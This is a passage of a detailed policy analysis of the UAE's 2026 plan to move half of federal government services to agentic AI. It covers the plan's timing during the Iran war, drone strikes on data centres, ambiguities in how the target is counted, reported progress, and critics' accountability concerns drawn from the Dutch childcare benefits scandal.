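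So far the agents look more like assistants than replacements. The government launched its first four in May, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes one that supports procurement teams and another that finds information for customer service staff. A third helps check data and review taxes. The fourth, for technical support, comes closest to doing a job itself, since it manages IT services as well as assisting the technical team.

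Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told The National that within a year or two AI agents would be able to do any task a person does with a keyboard and mouse. Nikhil D'Souza, who manages a human resources company in Dubai, expected employers to redesign jobs more than abolish them, with staff increasingly supervising and checking AI. Both could be right, since one person might supervise agents doing the work of several former colleagues. The same article notes that Amazon and the bank Standard Chartered have cited AI while cutting thousands of jobs. A government has less commercial pressure to cut jobs, and the UAE's has said it does not intend AI to replace people.

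### Does automation shrink a bureaucracy or preserve it?

Cutting "bureaucracy" can mean having fewer officials, as ZeroHedge wants, or fewer forms and shorter queues, which is mostly what the UAE promises. In April the Cabinet also adopted a code for "Zero Bureaucracy", but the Dubai Media Office describes its purpose as simpler procedures and better service and does not mention a smaller state. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) reports that the emirate of Abu Dhabi is spending that sum on its own AI programme and aims to make bureaucracy disappear. Residents may well stop seeing the paperwork while every department behind it remains.

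Automation can even keep a bad rule in place. Suppose the woman opening a café must supply a letter from her landlord that no official ever uses. While applicants like her have to fetch it themselves, they complain, and a minister may eventually abolish the requirement. Once an agent collects the letter in a second, nobody has much reason to complain. Officials may also add requirements more freely if each one takes them and the applicant almost no effort.

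The Cabinet text calls for redesigning policies and procedures, which should include asking whether each step is necessary, but the 50% target could discourage that. For example, a ministry might have ten services, of which four already use agentic AI and one of the other six is a pointless permit. Automating the permit would bring the ministry to five out of ten, or 50%, while abolishing it would leave four out of nine, or 44%. Unless the counting rules give ministries credit for abolishing services, a minister under pressure to meet the target would do better to automate the permit than to abolish it.

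Automation also creates work. Abhay Pandey, who runs a consulting group, told Ibrahim that as governments adopt AI, they will need more digital identity systems, compliance tools, cybersecurity and AI governance. He meant this as good news for the companies that supply them, but for people who want a smaller state, these are new costs that would reduce any savings.

### The case for faster permits

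The experts in Ibrahim's article for Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, make a more modest argument that does not depend on job cuts. They say delays in permits, licences and renewals are hidden costs for companies. If the café owner pays rent for 30 days while she waits for a licence, and an agent cuts the wait to five days, she saves 25 days' rent even if the licensing office keeps all its staff.

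Jad Haddad of the consultancy Oliver Wyman said predictability matters too. An owner who knows that approval takes five days can hire staff and order food for the sixth. He expected the biggest gains in busy services with many documents, clear rules and several agencies, such as immigration, licensing and procurement. In healthcare, the experts thought AI would handle claims and staff planning before it made clinical decisions. Hetarth Patel of the software company WebEngage said a single request to start a business could set off the licence, the compliance checks, the visa steps and the renewal reminders.

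These commentators are mostly consultants and technology executives, whose industries stand to gain when governments buy AI, and they were describing what agents could do, not measured results. Their case is still stronger than ZeroHedge's because both depend on agents handling routine files quickly and correctly, but ZeroHedge's also depends on the government being willing to let its employees go.

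## What did the conflict with Iran have to do with the timing?

Sheikh Mohammed made the announcement on 23 April, 15 days into a ceasefire, after Iran had fired more missiles and drones at the UAE than at any other country in the region. The Cabinet text gives no reason for the date, and the coverage does not establish whether the war influenced it. The government was probably working towards a plan of this kind anyway, but the war may have affected when it announced the plan and how heavily it promoted it.

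### Forty days of missiles and drones

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran began firing on the UAE the same day. A Tel Aviv University analysis by Fainberg and Fadlon, *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, dates the ceasefire to 8 April, after five weeks of sustained attacks. The UAE reported 52 more missiles and drones on the day of the ceasefire.

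Three days after the AI announcement, Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* reported, citing the Emirati defence ministry, that Iran had fired about 550 ballistic and cruise missiles and more than 2,200 drones at the UAE, which works out at almost 70 a day. Air defences stopped most of them, with help from an Israeli battery and several dozen Israeli troops, but some hit military and civilian targets.

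The damage to infrastructure was worst in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel sent laser system to UAE to protect it from Iranian missiles*. In Dubai, a drone set fire to a fuel tank at the international airport and halted flights. In the emirate of Abu Dhabi, a drone strike led the national oil company to shut the country's largest refinery, and an aluminium producer expected repairs to take up to a year. The attacks killed 12 civilians in the UAE, all foreigners.

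The ceasefire held for less than two weeks after the announcement. Iran struck the UAE again on 4 May, and an analysis on the Israeli news site Ynet warned the next day that this looked like "only the beginning". The UAE fended off another attack on 8 May, according to DW's *UAE charts its own course across the Middle East and Africa* (2026). By 10 July the ceasefire was crumbling, according to *US-Iran war* (Hilotin, 2026), an update for UAE residents. In August the UAE detected two more ballistic missiles from Iran, Al Bawaba's *UAE detects two ballistic missiles launched from Iran* (2026) reported. The conflict continued into early December, when US forces destroyed an Iranian drone that was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026).

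### Who mentioned the attacks?

Someone who read only the reports of the announcement could easily have missed the conflict with Iran. Charter 97 did not mention the attacks, nor did the OECD monitor's summaries of five reports from 23 April. The reports in Khaleej Times, The Decoder and The Deep Dive did not mention them in their openings. Marginal Revolution's blogger asked whether the announcement was only public relations but did not mention the war.

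*UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also left out the attacks and presented the plan as the next step in two decades of digital government. The magazine did cover the conflict's effects on business. Headlines listed beside the article included one about a software company's "geopolitical drag" and, later, one about a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

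None of these outlets mentioned that the dates coincided, though others outside this small sample may have.

The war was probably omitted because most outlets copied official wording. The Cabinet text never mentions the war, though it covers aviation fuel made from waste, a new system of postal addresses and the protection of rhinoceroses.

Articles about the war, in turn, left out the plan. Axios did not mention it in the report on Israeli air defences. More surprisingly, neither did DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026), which the German broadcaster published two months after the announcement. That article covered the UAE's business of building data centres and selling computing power, which reporters seem to have treated as a separate story from how the government issues licences.

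### Was the government trying to change the subject?

Showing that the announcement was a distraction would take an official's admission, signs that the government had brought the date forward, or embarrassing war news that it was trying to bury. The closest example of such news is from 19 April, when the UAE held initial talks with the United States about possible financial support if the war went on straining its economy. Nothing in the coverage connects those talks to the AI plan.

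There is better evidence that the authorities managed news about the war. DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence that officials repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. Police reportedly arrested 21 people in Dubai and 45 in Abu Dhabi over footage of the attacks or posts about them. According to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), the government stood out in the first ten days for its detailed figures on the attacks, then appeared to share less about how many it was stopping. One expert thought the reason might be operational security.

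The UAE was open early on, though. *What's behind the UAE's new era of transparency* (Sergie, 2026) described a briefing on 3 March at which generals and ministers explained their response to the attacks. They took no questions, but some officers stayed behind to discuss the wreckage on display.

The distraction explanation has the least evidence behind it. Playing down a strike is also a different tactic from publicising something else to draw attention away from it. A distraction would have been more useful to the government in March, when missiles were landing, than on 23 April, when the attacks had largely stopped.

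### Was it reassuring investors and residents?

The government had good reason to reassure people. Oil output fell by a third in March, hotels cut their prices as guests cancelled, and some foreign residents left. Most of the country's workers are foreigners, who can leave more easily than citizens.

Investors in AI were worried too. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a US legal and policy analysis, estimates that before the war the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States. It finds that building in the UAE would probably become less profitable than building in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year. It also cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI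 specialists studied in the country, which suggests that many of them could move elsewhere.

Other announcements fit this explanation. That week, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran a headline about Dubai's financial centre, which hoped to gain 25,000 jobs and $3.5 billion as the "world's first AI-native finance hub". An impact had damaged the front of a building there in March. Emirati newspapers carried a similar message in the following weeks. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) reported that the country's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, apparently on 8 May, the day of one of the renewed attacks. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quoted a speaker at a June forum as saying that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf.

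Sheikh Mohammed might have been expected to address investors in April if he had meant to reassure them. In the Cabinet text, the government promises faster services and lower costs, and warns ministers that it will judge them by how they adopt AI. The text does not discuss stability, security or the safety of investments.

An announcement can still reassure people even if that isn't its purpose. Telegram's Pavel Durov wrote that the UAE "is becoming invincible". That was a striking word for a country that had been under missile attack two weeks earlier, though he may not have been thinking of the missiles.

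In July, Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* argued that AI was a source of strength in wartime. It said the country's bet had been "paying off massively" before the war, which was now testing the UAE's prosperity. Unnamed business leaders told Axios that global AI investment had kept the UAE powerful despite the danger. Axios also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration was rewarding the UAE's help in the war with greater access to AI chips. The war may therefore have made it easier for the UAE to get chips but riskier to house them there.

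Axios was less admiring in places, calling the UAE's approach "as much opportunism as strategic vision". The article is mostly about Abu Dhabi's TAMM app and does not mention the federal 50% target. Investment in AI could help the UAE through the war even if the federal government never automated any services.

### Was the plan coming anyway?

The coverage shows that the UAE's leaders had been moving toward AI in government for years. The federal government had already launched AI systems for tracking laws and performance, and the Dubai Media Office traces the April plan back through the creation of a ministry for AI in 2020. But the coverage doesn't include a draft of the 50% target, or a Cabinet agenda listing it, from before 28 February, which would be the best evidence that the plan predated the war.

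Abu Dhabi had gone further. The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* set out the emirate's AI strategy for 2025 to 2027. In September, five months before the war, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced that the emirate's use of AI was "reaching operational scale" across all its departments. These plans cover only one emirate, but its ruler is also the federal president, so the idea was already familiar to him before the war.

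Other policies the Cabinet approved on 23 April also suggest earlier preparation. They cover the digital records and data sharing that agents will need, and officials could hardly have written and agreed them all in the two weeks since the ceasefire. The 50% target looks less well prepared, since the taskforce was still working out its requirements in May. It may have been a late addition to work already well advanced.

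Sheikh Mohammed gave his own reason for moving fast: "Technology is advancing and accelerating." This is plausible, because AI agents had become much more capable over the previous year. It explains why a government might make such a plan in 2026, but not why it chose that Thursday.

The war could also have delayed the announcement. A government facing 70 missiles and drones a day might well put off a speech about licences and procurement until the firing stopped. The war would then explain why the announcement came 15 days after the ceasefire, but not the plan itself. No source confirms this, but it fits the known dates at least as well as the idea that the announcement was meant to distract from the war.

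Renewed fighting after the announcement did not stop the plan. Sheikh Mohammed reviewed the project's progress on 12 May, four days after one of the attacks, and the Dubai Media Office reported that he called AI in government a strategic priority. The Cabinet approved the full strategy in November, while the conflict was still unresolved. Officials had plenty of chances to drop the plan, which suggests it was not only a response to the mood of April.

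### What if a drone hits the data centre?

The war did raise a practical question about the plan, because AI agents run on servers and Iran had damaged some of those in the UAE seven weeks before the announcement. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cloud runs on data centres with an address, and "that address can be hit by a drone".

On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region. Each zone is a separate group of data centres, so a customer with copies of its system in two zones can keep working if one fails. When two zones fail together, that customer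 may lose both copies.

The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In late July, Just Security wrote that AWS servers in both countries had been offline since early March, but did not say how many. Iran also said in early April that it had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Amazon and Oracle were among the companies the UAE enlisted in November to train its officials.

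It is unclear whether any federal service failed in March, but the café licence shows how one could. To issue it, the agent needs the identity system, the company register, the safety certificate and the payment system. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all four are working about 96% of the time, so the agent would be unable to issue licences for the equivalent of two weeks a year. If they all run in the same building, one drone strike could stop all four.

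Ordinary online services share much of this risk. Agents add to it because they also need an AI model, which usually runs on specialised chips that are harder to replace than ordinary servers. A ministry can fall back on officials with paper files only if it has kept enough people who know how to do the work. The more of a service an agency hands over to an agent, the more it needs to practise running that service without it.

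Data stored in the UAE is still vulnerable to attack. UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP* describes a "sovereign" cloud for Abu Dhabi, built with Microsoft and the local company Core42, that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. Such a system is meant to keep government data under the country's control. If all its servers are in the UAE, however, they are all within range of Iranian missiles. A backup abroad would be safer from missiles but would give another country's courts jurisdiction over residents' records.

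Iran can also use cyberattacks against the UAE. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official* reports more than 500,000 cyberattacks on the country each day. That figure probably includes many crude automated attempts, but an agent that can take payments and issue permits is a more rewarding target than a chatbot that only gives directions.

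Some analysts came close to connecting the strikes with AI-run government. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO told DW that data centres need to be protected like oil refineries or desalination plants. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's AI infrastructure. Both were discussing the data centre industry, and neither DW nor Just Security asked what a strike would do to a government that relied on AI agents.

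Abu Dhabi could provide some evidence, because TAMM was already handling renewals and payments when the attacks began. Axios interviewed the app's director general at length and discussed the war in the same article, but did not report whether the app kept working during the attacks.

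## Did specialists think the target could be met?

The two technology specialists in Computer Weekly's first article on the plan saw more difficulty in the ministries' own procedures and data than in computing power, which Iran's drones had shown to be vulnerable. One thought the government could reach 50% if the figure included services in which AI only assists. The other did not say whether the target could be met, but described work that takes several years.

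### What the two specialists expected

Manish Ranjan, a research director at the market research firm IDC, said the computing capacity for using agents on a large scale was "largely in place", which few other governments could claim. He thought the hardest part was redesigning workflows, policies and processes. He called that a "multi-year change management exercise" in a federal government, but did not say whether two years would be enough.

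The woman opening a café could run into both kinds of problem he describes, and more chips would solve neither. Her agent has to match her lease with her safety certificate. If one agency records addresses by plot number and the other by street name, the agent may find no match, whereas an official would have phoned a colleague. If a regulation requires an officer's signature, even a very capable agent cannot issue the licence until someone changes the regulation.

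Lisa Lyons of the consultancy Mercer told Ibrahim much the same in May. She expected agentic AI to spread only where institutions rethink workflows, roles and decision-making. Firms like hers sell advice on that kind of change, but the government seems to agree, since the April Cabinet text also promised to redesign policies and procedures.

Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly he thought the 50% target was achievable "if defined as AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", particularly for simple services that many people use. He did not expect the same of fully autonomous decisions in complex areas, where he saw problems of trust, governance and accountability.

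Roushdy was also less confident than Ranjan about computing power. He warned that a shortage of "sovereign" capacity, meaning capacity under the country's own control, could slow the work on sensitive data. Both men could be right, since a ministry might have plenty of commercial cloud capacity and still have to wait for servers on which it is allowed to process medical records.

Roushdy pointed to UAE Pass and TAMM as evidence that the country already had digital systems to build on. But TAMM belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Its success shows that Emirati officials can build such a service, but it doesn't show that the federal ministries are ready to do so.

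### How the definition decides the result

Roushdy's "if" matters more than it might seem. As an example with invented figures, suppose a government offers 100 services and handles 10 million transactions a year, each ending in one decision.

| Type of service | Number of services | Transactions per service | Total transactions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals, such as identity cards | 5 | 1,000,000 | 5 million | Handles the whole case; approves 60% itself and sends the rest to an officer |
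| Licences and permits | 15 | 200,000 | 3 million | Prepares the file for an officer, who decides |
| Rarely used certificates | 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 | Checks that applicants have attached the right papers |
| Complex cases, such as appeals | 40 | 40,000 | 1.6 million | Nothing |

Has this government moved half of its services to agentic AI? There are at least six ways to answer.

| What counts as moved to agentic AI | Share of services | Share of transactions |
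|---|---|---|
| An agent plays some part | 60% | 84% |
| An agent does most of the work | 20% | 80% |
| An agent decides without human approval | 5% | 30% |

In the last row, 5% represents the five renewal services in which an agent is allowed to decide, and 30% represents the 3 million renewals it approves by itself.

Roushdy's forecast belongs in the top row, where the government meets the target whether it counts services or transactions. In the middle row, it meets the target only if it counts transactions. Anyone who took Sheikh Mohammed's phrase "autonomous systems" literally would use the bottom row, where the government misses the target by either count.

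If the government counted transactions, it might meet the target without having agents make complex decisions. If agents decided every renewal instead of 60% of them, they would make 5 million of the 10 million decisions without deciding any licence applications or appeals. The target would be much harder to meet if the government counted services. Even if agents also decided every application for the 40 rarely used certificates, only 45 services would qualify, so the government would have to let agents decide applications for five types of licence as well.

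Counting transactions is also flawed because it gives renewing an identity card the same weight as refusing someone a business licence. A government that wanted outsiders to check its progress could publish all six figures. The UAE may already be collecting some of the necessary data. According to خليل, the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, in October described a federal "control tower" that records what agents do and how they reach decisions.

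The UAE has not said which row it will use, but its latest wording is closest to the top row. The Cabinet's April text gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and in May Dubai Protocol, a Dubai government site, still described models capable of "making decisions independently". The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November instead aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An official who uses an AI assistant arguably already works under such a model.

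The November wording may be an accident of translation, and the government's portal still referred in September to AI systems that make decisions. But if the wording is deliberate, the government has loosened the definition of the target after making the number firmer, and has adopted something close to Roushdy's condition.

### What the government had delivered by December

Most of what officials presented between May and early December consisted of plans. The table separates those from working software and reported results.

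| Date (2026) | Step | What kind of step it was |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Cabinet approves a list of services for the first phase | Plan |
| 20 May | Government launches four agents | Deployment, without published results |
| June | 50 federal bodies begin choosing one service or operation each | Plan |
| June | Two central bodies set goals of 75% | Plan |
| August | Officials launch a workstream for policy and strategy | Plan |
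| September | Project moves into its implementation phase | Decision to proceed |
| 23 November | Government unveils Mira, an assistant for the public | Announcement of a service due in March 2027 |
| 25 November | Cabinet approves the strategy and the FedAI platform | Plan and infrastructure |
| 26 November | Trade press reports faster services at the industry ministry | Reported results, partly from a pilot |
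| 27 November | 17 partners join FedAI | Announcement |

The Cabinet's list for the first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Aletihad's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities* (2026). The article does not name the services, so readers cannot tell what share of the government they represent.

Judging by The National's descriptions, the four agents launched two days later mostly help employees, so most of them would fit the top row of the example and probably no other.

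On the day of the launch, Al Gergawi said that his Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was already using about 140 agentic assistants, Aletihad reported. That is a real sign of activity, but the figure doesn't measure how much work the assistants do. Employees might depend on them every day, or they might be experiments that few people open.

#### Fifty services in ninety days

In June more than 300 officials from 50 federal bodies attended a workshop that began a 90-day programme. Outlets differed on the programme's goal. Sharjah24 (2026), a news site, reported that each body would choose one service or operation and go through phases of "exploration, design, and implementation planning". Middle East AI News reported in *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* that each body would start to implement its choice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *UAE Brings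 Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* that each would launch its choice within the 90 days.

Under Sharjah24's version, a ministry could finish on time with a good plan and no working agent. Events in September fit that version best. The 90 days ended about a week into the month. Middle East AI News reported that the ministerial council for AI met that month to review a first phase of training staff, surveying services and setting priorities. The projects ministries had submitted would "now move into the coming phase", in which the government would launch them.

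Even if all 50 bodies had each launched a service, they would have converted only about 3% of the federal government's 1,633 digital services. Those services could account for a much larger share of transactions, though, because the workshop's criteria for choosing a service included how many transactions it handles and how many people it serves, along with clear procedures and usable data. These criteria favour the simple, busy services that Roushdy considered most promising.

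#### Higher goals and harder work to count

The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each pledged in June to convert 75% of their operations and services to AI agents within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. The ministry planned to assess its readiness, train people and run pilots before launching agents in full. A higher goal is not progress in itself. Both bodies also created awards for their best agents, and the ministry's award is for measurable impact, which gives staff a reason to care about more than the number of conversions.

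In August officials extended the project to policymaking, forecasting and the design of government bodies. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) gives the overall goal that month as half of "operations, services, and tasks", which adds another unit to count. Policy work is hard to measure as a percentage. If an agent summarises the research for a new water policy, it is unclear whether the ministry has converted a task, a whole operation or nothing. The officials discussed frameworks for classifying tasks, which might eventually settle this.

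#### A shared platform

FedAI, the platform the Cabinet approved in November, gives federal bodies a single gateway to AI models and lets them share the agents they build. That should help with the fragmented older systems Roushdy worried about, because 50 bodies will not each have to solve the same technical problems.

The platform also makes his warning about sovereign computing more important. Under the new strategy, at least 90% of agentic models and systems should run within secure government infrastructure, so spare capacity in an ordinary commercial cloud will be of limited use. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) names six of the 17 partners: the Emirati telecoms group e&, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and Arabic.AI, a UAE company that builds Arabic language models. It does not specify how much capacity the partners will provide,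 or when.

A ministry needs more than access to a platform to convert a service. The harder problem Ranjan described remains, because an agent on FedAI still needs a regulation that allows it to act and records that agree with one another.

#### Targets without a starting point

The strategy also calls for improving the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. A ministry that already gets 95 decisions in 100 right could cut its errors by 90%, from five in 100 to one in 200, but it could not get 90% more decisions right. No one could confirm that cut without having measured the original error rate. Neither Gulf News' text of the Cabinet's decisions nor Gokulan's summary of the strategy gives a starting figure.

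In May Al Gergawi had presented an even bolder goal, to improve the accuracy and quality of decisions by 100%. If this also refers to a reduction in errors, it would mean making none. He may have meant the figure, like his figure of 800,000 employees, more as encouragement than as a measurement.

In the coverage from May to early December, no official says what share of services or operations the government has already converted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the project is ahead of schedule or well behind it.

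### Five days to five minutes

The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology has come closest to showing results. It has redesigned 19 services, including industrial permits, customs exemptions and halal certificates, and combined 15 of them into a single package for investors. Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes* reports that processing now takes five minutes instead of five days. Applicants no longer have to fill in any of the 275 fields once required. Preparing an application for a customs exemption takes one minute, down from 15.

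These would be impressive improvements for a factory owner waiting to import a machine. An application probably spent most of the five days in a queue, but the owner benefits as much from removing the queue as from faster processing.

It is harder to tell how well the figures would apply elsewhere. Technical Review Middle East does not report whether five minutes is an average or the best case, how many applications the system handled, how often it made mistakes or whether an officer approved the outcome. The ministry tested the system in 12 of the country's largest factories, and a small workshop with incomplete records may not get its permit as quickly. By comparison, Aletihad reports that a separate federal programme has assessed more than 620 industrial companies.

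The ministry also says the new system saves employees about 14,600 hours a year. That is exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, which looks more like an estimate than a total from timesheets. The assistant does not officially open until March 2027, so at least part of the yearly figure must be a projection. The claimed saving equals the working time of about eight employees, at roughly 1,800 hours each per year.

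Some of the improvement may have little to do with agents. A ministry can use ordinary software to remove form fields by filling them from records the government already holds. The ministry began this work in 2021, when it set up customer councils to find out what was wrong with its services. Ranjan's view that redesign is the slow part looks right here, since five years passed between the first councils and the five-minute permit.

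Other ministries have also been simplifying procedures under the government's Zero Bureaucracy campaign, and some may have done enough to add agents within months. If so, part of the years of redesign that Ranjan described is already done. The industry ministry's example is not enough to show whether other ministries are ready, because the government would naturally publicise its best case first.

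### Has the deadline moved?

The government has not announced a change to the April 2028 deadline. By early December 2026, a little over seven of the 24 months had passed, and officials had spent about five of those surveying services, training staff and choosing where to start.

Other officials have kept repeating "within two years", as Al Olama did in October. Al Gergawi said it on 23 November, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026), and Sheikh Hamdan said it a few days later. Taken literally, their statements would give the government until November 2028. Gokulan, however, reminded readers that the two years began in April.

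April 2028 is the fairest deadline to hold the government to, because it is the only one that follows from the original announcement. The UAE Government portal's "by 2028" is ambiguous, and Gulf News' summary of the November strategy lists the 50% target without a date.

The schedule for Mira suggests that officials are still working towards the target. Mira is an AI assistant that people will be able to ask for a government service in their own language. It will then identify the responsible agency, gather the documents and start the process. The government plans to open it in March 2027 with a first group of services, including residency, identity documents and passport renewals, and to add all the others by the end of that year, almost four months before the April deadline. Officials held a workshop on 30 November to speed up government bodies' preparations, according to Emirates 24|7's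 *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026).

Al Gergawi said in May that he was confident the government would exceed 50%. For services, it could pass that figure very quickly with Mira. If every service is available through an AI agent by the end of 2027, and the government counts that as conversion, it will have converted 100% of its services, although it would still have to convert its internal operations separately. In the invented example, an assistant like Mira would raise both figures in the top row to 100%, but the bottom row would stay at 5% and 30% if the officers behind it still made decisions as before.

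## Who would answer for the decisions of an AI-run government?

If an officer wrongly refuses the café licence, the applicant can ask the officer for reasons and complain to a superior, but she may not know whom to ask if an agent refuses it. Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh argue in *Beware of Government by AI* that nobody would have to answer to her. Project Syndicate published the essay in April 2026, and the Taipei Times reprinted it. Ramos oversaw the development of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister of digital transformation. They call the UAE's plan "reckless" and worry that other governments will feel pressure to follow it.

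They wrote within days of the announcement, before the government had published any rules for its agents. Officials do not seem to have answered them directly, but the rules and statements issued since May relate to most of their points.

### "A vendor's metric"

The government assesses ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call speed of adoption "a vendor's metric", which suits a software company counting the customers who have installed its product but not a government that owes people a duty of care. Sheikh Mohammed ended his announcement with the principle "People come first", according to the Dubai Media Office, but the two writers think the plan's design contradicts it.

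They leave out "quality of implementation", which Sheikh Mohammed's post also lists, but since nobody has defined it, their complaint about incentives mostly holds.

In August Mohammed bin Taliah, who heads the public services part of the project, said the government would judge an AI assistant by whether it completes the service and gets people what they want. The number of messages it exchanges with them would not count, according to the Dubai daily Al Bayan. This is a better measure than speed of adoption because it is much closer to what an applicant cares about. But it doesn't cover whether the decision was right, since people can want things they shouldn't get, such as a licence for a café with an unsafe kitchen or an early end to an audit.

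In their essay, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that democratic accountability erodes through "a series of procurement decisions" that displace human oversight without anyone announcing it. Several of the nine companies that Ata lists as helping to train federal staff also sell AI systems. They are well placed to teach officials how to use AI agents, but have less reason to teach them when not to use them.

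### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh support their case with scandals from the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. In the Dutch scandal, the best known, they say a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud and treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. Parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros they did not owe. Some lost their homes, and the state took more than 2,000 children into care.

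The Dutch tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score. Officials examined the cases with the highest scores, without seeing what had raised the scores. If parents could not prove part of their costs, the authority often reclaimed everything. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove the last €200 of its own contribution might have to repay all of it. Dutch courts accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

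The essay simplifies some of this. It dates the accusations to 2021, but the authority had been making them for years before Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over them that year. The model caused only some of the harm. Officials also targeted families by investigating whole childminding agencies, and the harsh reading of the law turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

Dutch officials made the final decisions, and the model only chose whom to investigate. The affair is therefore weaker evidence against autonomous AI than the essay implies. It also casts doubt on the UAE's main reassurance since April, that people will stay in charge, because the officials' reviews did not protect the families.

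The closest equivalent in the UAE so far is one of its first four agents, which is officially described only as checking data and reviewing taxes. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reported in May that the government would use the new tools in tax auditing, among other areas. If the agent picks which taxpayers to audit, it does much the same job as the Dutch model. The UAE does not tax personal incomes, so a mistake would mostly hurt businesses, including small ones like the café.

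Residency is a more worrying case than tax. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses legal status because an AI system cannot interpret the employer's filings. Most of the UAE's workers are foreigners, and residency is among the first services planned for Mira, the assistant due to launch in March. A worker without valid residency may have to leave before anyone hears an objection, whereas the Dutch families could stay in the country while they fought their cases.

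#### Why scale matters

The essay also argues that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, whereas an AI agent's mistake can harm thousands before anyone notices. But caseworkers together make thousands of mistakes.

Suppose officials decide a million residency renewals a year and get 2% of them wrong, making 20,000 errors scattered more or less at random. An AI agent that gets 1% wrong makes only 10,000, but nearly all of them might affect people whose names are spelled differently in two government databases. When one of these people applies again, a second officer might spot the problem, while the same agent will probably repeat the error. Once officials find the fault, though, they can correct it for everyone at once.

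Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC had a similar worry. He told Computer Weekly that bias is "a particular concern in multilingual, multicultural populations like the UAE", and that governments should test their models before launch and keep auditing them afterwards. An agent could have an overall error rate of only 1% and still wrongly refuse nearly everyone in a small group.

#### "Human leads, AI enables"

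The UAE has answered fears of machines in charge partly with the principle "human leads, AI enables". The principle applies to the policymaking part of the project, as Webindia123 also reported, so a worker whose renewal an AI agent has refused could not rely on it.

Middle East AI News wrote that bringing AI into executive decision-making "may well test" the principle. The principle also doesn't define leading, which could mean anything from setting the rules once a year to reading every file.

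The National's editorial *The UAE is on a journey* (2026) promised that humans would "remain at the heart of public service", a few paragraphs after explaining that a trained agent can work "with minimal supervision". The two claims are compatible if people concentrate on the difficult cases. The Dutch affair suggests also asking whether those people can see why the software flagged a case and have the time and authority to disagree with it.

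### Who made the decision?

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh believe that every algorithm scandal raises the questions "Who is in charge, and who made the decision?" and that a government run by agentic AI has no clear answers. In a Fox News column, Kurt Knutsson attributes almost the same worry to "critics", who ask whether the system, its developer or the agency using it is responsible for a mistake. They also think the speed of the rollout leaves little room for error. The questions are fair, but Knutsson doesn't name the critics, so a reader cannot tell whether they have studied the UAE's plan or were talking about AI in general.

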